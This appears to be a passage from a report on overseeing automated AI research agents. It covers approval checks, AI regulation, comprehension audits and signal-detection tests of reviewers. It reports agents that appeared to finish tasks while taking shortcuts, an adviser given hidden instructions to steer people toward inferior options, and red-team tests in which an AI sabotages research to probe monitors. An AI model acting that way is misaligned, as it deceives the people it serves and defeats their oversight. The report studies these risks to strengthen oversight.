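| Failure rate | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed code for data and statistics | 20% | 35% |
| Code written by the language model | 45% | 70% |

Human approval lowered the failure rate by 20 percentage points (averaged across the rows), and fixed code lowered it by 30 (averaged across the columns). Each estimate has a standard error of about 11 points, so the effect of fixed code is fairly clear, but the effect of human approval could be chance. The combination looks slightly better than the two separate effects would suggest, but Zhu, Wang and Zhang acknowledge that the sample is far too small to establish this.

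The design can't isolate the effect of approving the question, because the researchers switched all three approvals on or off together. In the main experiment, infeasible questions were the primary fault in 17 unconstrained runs and four constrained ones. That difference could have come from a person picking the question or from the agent having better information. In an earlier study of the same system, *HLER* (2026), 87% of questions were feasible when the agent took the dataset's contents into account, compared with 41% when it didn't.

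One of the published cases also shows how little a person can know from the question alone. An agent proposed to study whether a Chinese rural health insurance scheme reduced inflammation, a sign of ill health, by comparing rural residents with urban ones. The question seemed sensible and passed, and no reviewer could have seen from its wording the problem that statistical checks later found. The two groups had already been following different trends before the scheme began, so comparing them couldn't reveal its effect. Early drafts understated this problem, but a person eventually refused to publish the study.

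An early check can do more when the proposal contains an error that someone can find by looking up the facts. *pAI-Econ-claude* (2026) describes another economics system with checks and human approvals, and compares its papers with those of an AI assistant that had neither. Evaluators preferred the system's papers in four of five tasks. The gap was largest in a task where the researchers had planted a false claim about an institution to test whether the system would catch it before building a model. But this was a single task, and the study compared whole workflows, so the early check may not explain the gap.

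Zhu, Wang and Zhang also offer a formula for the share of a supervisor's attention that should go to approving specific steps, as opposed to general supervision:

λ* = (1 ÷ ψA) × ln(χ × n × ψA ÷ ψZ)

Here n is the number of candidate outputs an agent produces, and χ is higher when their quality varies less. ψA and ψZ measure how productive attention is when spent on approvals and on general supervision, respectively. If ψA is 4, ψZ is 2 and χ is 2, the best share of attention to give to approvals rises from 35% with one candidate to 75% with five. The formula also allows for cases where human approval isn't worthwhile. But it assumes that coordination problems grow in proportion to the number of candidates, and the experiment didn't record how long anyone spent on an approval. The formula is more useful as a reason to expect more work for reviewers than as a way to decide how many reviewers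 are needed.

None of the failures in these studies harmed people outside the project. The experiments show that constraints can make automated research more credible, which should prevent some harm if people act on its findings. A credible study can still have a dangerous purpose, and the reviewers weren't looking for one.

### What law and standards require

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act comes closest to making problem formulation a legal duty. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect access to jobs, education or essential public services. Companies that develop these systems must follow suitable practices for managing their training, validation and test data. The practices cover design choices, the data's origin and preparation, and possible biases and gaps. Companies must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent.

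That last requirement addresses the fault in the care-management tool. A developer would have to state the assumption that cost represents medical need, and a regulator or customer could then challenge it. The duty falls on the company whether a person or an agent chose the target. But an agent could also write the documentation, and a written assumption is only useful if somebody competent examines it.

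Article 10 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus" amendments postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. There is therefore no record yet of what the article prevents.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, except for testing in real-world conditions. An agent can therefore choose a bad target and run many experiments on existing records without breaching Article 10. A company that hopes to sell the result still has a reason to document its work well from the start, because the documentation may be hard to reconstruct later.

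The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map covers the work before a system exists. An organisation describes the system's purpose and setting, compares its expected benefits and costs, and considers who could be affected. It should also check whether its measures capture what they are meant to represent. The results should inform an initial decision on whether to go ahead.

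Map covers nearly everything people should consider when they frame a problem, including whether to drop it. Unlike Article 10, it applies from the beginning and to any kind of AI system. However, the framework is voluntary, and nobody appears to have measured how many projects it has changed or stopped. An organisation can also delegate the exercise to an agent, in which case the same system would both propose the project and assess its risks.

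### One proposal, from screening to use

Suppose a hospital gives an agent a broad area to work in, such as using patient records to improve treatment. The agent has read about the 2019 study of the care-management tool, so it avoids cost as a target. It proposes to predict how many chronic conditions doctors will have recorded for each patient a year from now. The 3% of patients with the highest forecasts will get extra care. The patients have agreed to let their records be used for research, and the plan requires the forecasts to be equally accurate for every racial group.

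This is a careful proposal, and its target resembles the one that selected the most Black patients of the three Obermeyer and colleagues compared. But doctors can only record a condition in someone who comes to see them, so people who live far from a clinic or can't take time off work will have fewer recorded conditions than equally ill people who visit often. If 1,000 of the hospital's 10,000 patients rarely see a doctor and are as ill as everyone else, they should get about 30 of the 300 places, but they might get almost none.

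Nobody has run this proposal through the checks, but their design suggests what would happen.

| Check | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of goals and hypotheses | Passes | The text describes nothing dangerous |
| AutoML with fairness measures and flags | Passes | Accuracy is equal across racial groups, and the table has no column for difficulty in reaching a clinic |
| Human approval, as in HLER | Passes | The data exist, and a forecast makes no claim about cause and effect |
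| Ethics and Society Review | Might be changed | The panel often asks about representation, but a project without a grant never reaches it |
| Article 10 | Doesn't apply yet | Development on existing records is exempt |
| Map function | Might be changed | It asks whether recorded conditions represent illness, but the hospital can skip it |

The project also needs too little computing power to reach a spending limit, and it involves none of the decisions that AI companies might reserve for people. A critic running on another model might point out the flaw, since understanding it takes only general knowledge. The agent could correctly reply that recorded conditions are a better measure than cost, and a busy reviewer might accept that reply.

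The tool would probably count as high-risk if a European hospital began using it after the new rules applied, and Article 10 would then require its developer to examine the data for gaps. By then, the hospital would have a working model with good test results. The developer could find the gap by comparing the records with a household health survey, or by asking clinic staff which patients they rarely see. Either check would take perhaps a few days, and would have been easier to do before the agent chose its target.

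## Checks on the record and on the people who approve it

Once an agent has started work, a reviewer can judge the project from its record rather than from a proposal. The hospital's agent would have produced code, logs, test results and a list of selected patients. Any of these might show that people who rarely see a doctor are missing, but only to someone who reads them and knows enough to object.

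### What the record contains

Most public research agents come with only part of the record a reviewer would need. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or the step-by-step logs needed to reproduce a run. This gap is serious because auditors do much better with logs and code than with the paper alone, and because Fujimura's reviewer found so much by rerunning each study.

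Even a complete log can be hard to interpret. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, report on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. Agents sometimes appeared to have finished a task, but closer review showed they had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. Passi and Singh distinguish a method, which a scientific community has agreed on, from an agent's "working", which the agent improvises and revises. A log might show that the care project's agent deleted every patient with no visits in the past year. A reviewer who knew nothing about access to clinics could mistake this for routine data cleaning and miss the harm.

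The volume of papers is another obstacle. Pal and Mueller (2026), in *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, describe software that maps an agent's papers, placing similar ones close together and colouring them by review score. They tried it on the first 103 papers from FARS, an automated research system that wrote more than 166 papers after it started running in February 2026. Low-scoring papers more often had weak comparisons with existing methods, missing related work and too little statistical checking. The scores came from an automated reviewer, so the map won't show flaws that the reviewer missed. Three-quarters of the papers also scored between 5 and 6, so the scores give a person little help in deciding what to read.

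For problem formulation, the map's more useful feature is that it shows which topics an agent moves towards over time. CarCorp's aim changed gradually over several months, and a person looking at one week's work might not have noticed. A map of the whole programme could show that kind of drift, though Pal and Mueller say clearly that the map doesn't check whether the claims are true.

### Testing whether anyone understands the work

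In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) propose audits of leading AI companies in which auditors test the people responsible for the work as well as reading the files. Each audit covers a "contribution", a piece of research that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a completed experiment, a new dataset or a change to how it trains models. The people who directed the work and accepted the results have to answer for it, even if agents did all of it over hundreds of runs.

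An audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors with expert technical knowledge learn how the company's systems and research processes work.
2. They follow the company's research and choose contributions to audit. They pick some at random and others because the work is important or because people seem to have stopped reading what the agents produce.
3. They study the code, results and decision records without telling the team.
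4. They call the team to a meeting at short notice and question its members for up to about 90 minutes. The team may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or compose answers.
5. They grade the team's understanding and write a report, which the team can appeal.
6. The company fixes any problems, and the auditors check that it has done so.

The auditors expect a thorough understanding of the design, the software's behaviour and the reasons for decisions made along the way, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field struggles with that. One person doesn't have to know everything, but somebody on the team must be able to answer questions about each important point. Team members must also say if they learned an answer only after finishing the work, because the audit concerns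 what they understood when they approved it.

The grades are pass, conditional pass and failure. A single critical gap or a pattern of poor answers about an important part of the work results in failure. The company must then stop releasing any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors have verified the repair. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw affected releases. Missing the meeting puts the work on hold until the meeting takes place, and an appeal doesn't lift the restrictions. The individuals involved face no discipline, because people who fear punishment are more likely to hide what they don't know.

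Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional team whose software tries many training configurations and automatically promotes the model with the best score. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software excludes runs that stop early. When a colleague is asked to point to the relevant code, he or she finds that it gives unfinished runs the median score for any missing tests, so the software could have promoted one of them. Nobody in the room knows whether that has happened. The team fails the check, although people had reviewed every change to the code.

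Nobody has tried the method yet. The proposed pilot would run at least 22 audits over about three months and take roughly 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's. If 10% of contributions would fail an audit and the auditors pick at random, 22 audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, the auditors would need 45 audits for the same chance. Both figures assume that failures are independent. The audits could show that a problem exists without finding every case. If the company completed 1,000 contributions during the pilot (an invented figure), the auditors would examine about 2% of them.

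Most of the benefit would therefore have to come from changing how people work between audits. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. That is encouraging, because accountability was one of the ways framing a problem could stop harm, and the AutoML users suggested that people lose it when they sign off work they haven't done. An audit might also restrict the number of projects, because a team that has to understand everything it accepts can accept only what it has time to understand. This would bring back part of the limit that scarce staff time used to impose.

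Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition could lead a company to weaken its audits, and that auditors who depend on the company for income or access may be lenient.

Their evidence that people are paying less attention comes from public AI projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by about 64% for code with detectable AI use and 54% for other code. But the median regular contributor was also submitting nearly three times as much code. Multiplying the comment rate by the amount of code suggests that reviewers may be writing at least as many comments as before, spread over far more code. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different groups of contributors. The share of non-AI changes that a second person reviewed stayed at about 80%, so people still seem to be reviewing,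 but with less attention for each line.

### When experts go along with the agent

An audit of understanding is most useful if the people explaining the decisions also made them. A randomised trial published in October 2026 suggests that they may not have. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate cause from coincidence. Each participant analysed a set of observational data with an AI coding agent and then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

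The analysis involved four decisions with two defensible options each, and the final recommendation was the fifth. A coin flip determined which option the participant's agent would favour in each decision. The agent made the best honest case it could for that option, and participants didn't know it had been assigned a preference.

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. If a share d of choices followed the agent and the rest ignored it, the rest would still match the coin flip half the time:

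d + (1 − d) ÷ 2 = 0.86

This gives d = 0.72, so on this simple model the agent settled nearly three-quarters of the decisions. The agent's preference also made people 53 percentage points more likely to abandon a position they had already taken.

The agent had less influence when it argued for a particular final recommendation. The effect was 17 points, which could be due to chance. But by then the four earlier decisions had already shaped much of the outcome. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for those decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A company could reserve the final decision for a person and still let an agent determine most of the outcome.

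The participants' accounts did not reveal this. More than half felt the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. A comprehension audit might not detect the problem in people like these, who remembered most of their decisions accurately and could give good reasons for them. Auditors would probably have to ask what the team had considered and rejected, and look for evidence of it in records from the time.

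Because both options in the trial were defensible, it measured deference rather than error. Accepting a competent assistant's suggestion may have been sensible, and nobody tested whether these experts would have accepted a bad one. Still, as Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out, choices between defensible options usually depend on the experience and values of whoever makes them. Choosing what to measure is a decision of this kind. If every copy of a model favours the same option, thousands of analysts could make the same choice, each believing they had made it independently.

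Some evidence suggests that people also follow bad advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment with 233 people, some of whom consulted an AI adviser with hidden instructions to promote an inferior option. Its advice raised their odds of preferring that option roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of the people it advised called the advice helpful, compared with 97.5% of those who had a neutral adviser. The experiment used everyday choices, such as which fitness tracker to buy, so experts working in their own field might do better.

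### How oversight wears down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that current agents make people worse at supervising them. (Passi also co-wrote the study of CarCorp.) An agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests, a problem known as approval fatigue. It also produces plans, logs and messages faster than anyone can follow. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice and gradually loses track of what is going on. The user may then be badly prepared to step in when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983.

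In research that Mitchell and colleagues cite, some experienced programmers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that, because developers train models on human feedback, careless approval could reinforce the behaviour that people failed to examine.

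The argument is plausible, but it rests on research into other kinds of automation, studies of chatbots and essay writing, and programmers' accounts of their own work. None of this measures whether or how quickly scientists' judgement declines after they hand experiments to an agent. Passi and Singh warn that a more reliable agent can be harder to supervise because its user becomes complacent.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and help users regain their understanding of the work. They want organisations to rotate supervisors, preserve their skills and teach them to recognise fatigue. In the care project, an analyst might preserve those skills by still preparing some of the records by hand each month. This would restore some of the contact with the data that revealed faults in the past, but it would take up some of the time that automation saves.

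*The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that human supervision can become a rubber stamp when the machine supplies the framing, the alternatives and the default recommendation. Extra time wouldn't solve this. An agent that formulates a problem supplies all three, so the researchers who told their swarm to write up topic 3 had a real choice, but only among the topics the agents had listed. The paper also notes, however, that AI can show people options they wouldn't have considered, and Fujimura's agents listed far more questions than CarCorp's staff discussed.

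### Testing reviewers with flawed proposals

Ding and colleagues treat human review as a stage of automated research that needs evidence of its reliability, like any other stage. If a record contains only the word "approved", nobody can tell from it whether the reviewer decided carefully. They cite an experiment in which people gave a coding agent feedback based only on its visible output. None of the full tasks succeeded, because the faults were in code that the reviewers couldn't see, and the work recovered when they had access to the code. A poor result may therefore be due as much to what reviewers can see as to how good they are.

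One way to measure review is to mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and count how many of the flawed ones the reviewer rejects. Airport security software does something similar when it inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags and records whether the screener reports them. Outside organisations also send clinical laboratories samples with known results and check the laboratories' answers. Laboratory staff often know which samples are tests and may take extra care with them, even though American rules require them to treat the samples like any patient's. The airport method avoids this problem because the images appear without warning.

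AI companies have less experience with such tests. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to try them on the people who make reserved decisions. Chan and colleagues have proposed a related test called oversight red-teaming, in which an organisation directs an AI system to sabotage research and checks whether its safeguards detect the sabotage. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated monitoring rather than what the people in charge understand.

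Suppose a company plants 40 flawed proposals over a year and its reviewers override 26 of them. The catch rate and its standard error are:

26 ÷ 40 = 0.65

√(0.65 × 0.35 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.075

The 95% range therefore runs from about 50% to 80%. If the same reviewers read all 400 harmful proposals in the earlier example, they would let about 140 through, but the true figure could be from 80 to 200. To narrow the range to 5 points either side, the company would have to plant about 350 proposals, and the reviewers would have to read every one.

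The planted flaws also have to resemble real ones. Suppose the reviewers caught 25 of the 30 obvious flaws but only one of the ten subtle ones, for an overall catch rate of 65%. If 80% of the real flaws that reach them are subtle, they would catch only about 25% of real flaws (0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.83). A company could easily report the 65% in good faith.

As with the screening software, a catch rate also needs a false-alarm rate beside it. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, combines the two rates to separate a reviewer's ability to tell good proposals from bad from their general readiness to reject:

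d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means the reviewer needs less evidence to reject something. The figures below are invented.

| Reviewer | Flawed proposals rejected | Sound proposals rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
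| A | 65% | 10% | 1.67 | 0.45 |
| B | 90% | 35% | 1.67 | −0.45 |
| C | 65% | 65% | 0 | −0.39 |

Reviewers A and C have the same catch rate, but C does no better than rejecting at random. B catches more flaws than A only by rejecting more research overall, both flawed and good. Whether a company should prefer A or B depends on how much harm a missed flaw would do and how much good research the company is willing to delay.

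*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used this theory to compare an AI system that made recommendations with one designed to help people assess hypotheses. Overall performance was the same with both, but the recommendations shifted the threshold at which people said yes. People who knew more about the task were better at telling the cases apart, but their thresholds were no more stable. This suggests that a company should test reviewers in their normal working conditions, including any advice from the agent, because a reviewer who judges a proposal well on its own may do worse when an agent has already recommended approval.

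Testing reviewers with planted flaws might also improve their reviews, because people tend to miss things they rarely see and the tests would make flaws more common. If so, the measured catch rate would apply only while the tests continued. The company would also need a reliable way to withdraw approved planted proposals before an agent carries them out.

### What scientists want to keep

The research institute Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists about where they would accept help from agents. According to Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published in November 2026, many were happy to hand over large datasets, coding, documentation and administrative work. Five concerns affected their trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. They wanted to know which sources an agent had left out, whether it had followed the requested method and which files it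 had opened. Good logs could show the last two, but identifying missing sources is harder because someone has to know what the agent should have found.

Some scientists wanted to do parts of the research themselves as well as check the AI's work. One biologist declined to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was willing to automate routine descriptions of methods and results, according to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026). Ai2 also describes an early-career biologist who limited their use of AI while learning skills they hoped to teach. Another researcher questioned whether a correct result was enough if the person doing the research had learned nothing.

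The 17 people interviewed did not agree on a boundary. They came from an existing network, so they can't represent scientists in general, and Ai2 presents the interviews as exploratory. Their preferences also don't show that research is safer when people supply the ideas. But they suggest that some scientists would choose to keep formulating problems themselves even if an agent could do it well. People who still practise problem formulation may be better at noticing when an agent does it badly.

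One political scientist worried that restrictions on what AI systems can discuss would obstruct research into political violence and human rights abuses. Blocking such research would be a false alarm, which a catch rate does not count. It can also do harm, so a reviewer who rejects more readily is not necessarily more cautious.

The interviewees also wanted someone to remain responsible for the results. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that this must be the scientist, because an AI system can't bear moral responsibility. On this view, scientists must oversee their agents carefully, disclose what the agents contributed and answer questions about the work.

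Passi and Singh agree that people need to supervise agents, but warn that people given responsibility without power become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they couldn't have prevented. They argue that to oversee a system effectively, people must understand it, see what it is doing, have control over it and be able to intervene in time. A scientist who receives a finished paper on a question an agent chose may understand the system and see what it did, but has mostly missed the chance to control it or intervene. When people framed their own problems, the analyst who might have to defend a target had usually been able to change it.

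### Sound answers to questionable questions

The hospital's tool would probably do well on most of these checks. Its logs would show a valid analysis, and another agent could rerun the study and get the same numbers. In a comprehension audit, the team could explain why it chose recorded conditions over cost and how accurate the forecasts were. An auditor might ask which patients were missing from the records, and a team that couldn't justify its dataset could fail. An audit like this is probably the best chance of finding the fault by checking finished work. But it depends on the auditor thinking of the question, and a team that had considered the missing patients and gone ahead anyway would probably pass.

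The grading rules make that outcome more likely. Bodkin and colleagues don't count an error of scientific judgement as a failure if the team understands what it did. In their second fictional case, an engineer can't justify discarding an odd test result but passes because they can explain what happened and discuss the weakness. This rule encourages honesty and keeps the audit focused on comprehension. It also means auditors can recommend a better target but can't stop a project because its target is bad.

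A record helps even less when the purpose is harmful. A university that splits one poor student's scholarship among four richer applicants could have clean data, reproducible results and staff who understand every line of the model, and could pass an audit of all three with the highest marks.

Flawed-proposal tests come closer, because a company can plant a bad question as easily as a bad method. But it can only plant questions that someone has already recognised as bad. Before 2019, anyone writing test proposals for care-management software might well have used medical cost as the target in the examples meant to be sound, since most of the industry used it. The company would then have recorded a false alarm when a reviewer correctly rejected one of those examples.

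Recording the alternatives would help a little. Fujimura's agents wrote down the five questions they pursued and the 72 they rejected, so a reader can see what else each agent might have done with its 12 hours. But the reader would still need a view about what people outside the project need to conclude that a rejected question mattered more, or that none of the 77 was worth asking, and they can't get that from any log of the agent's work.
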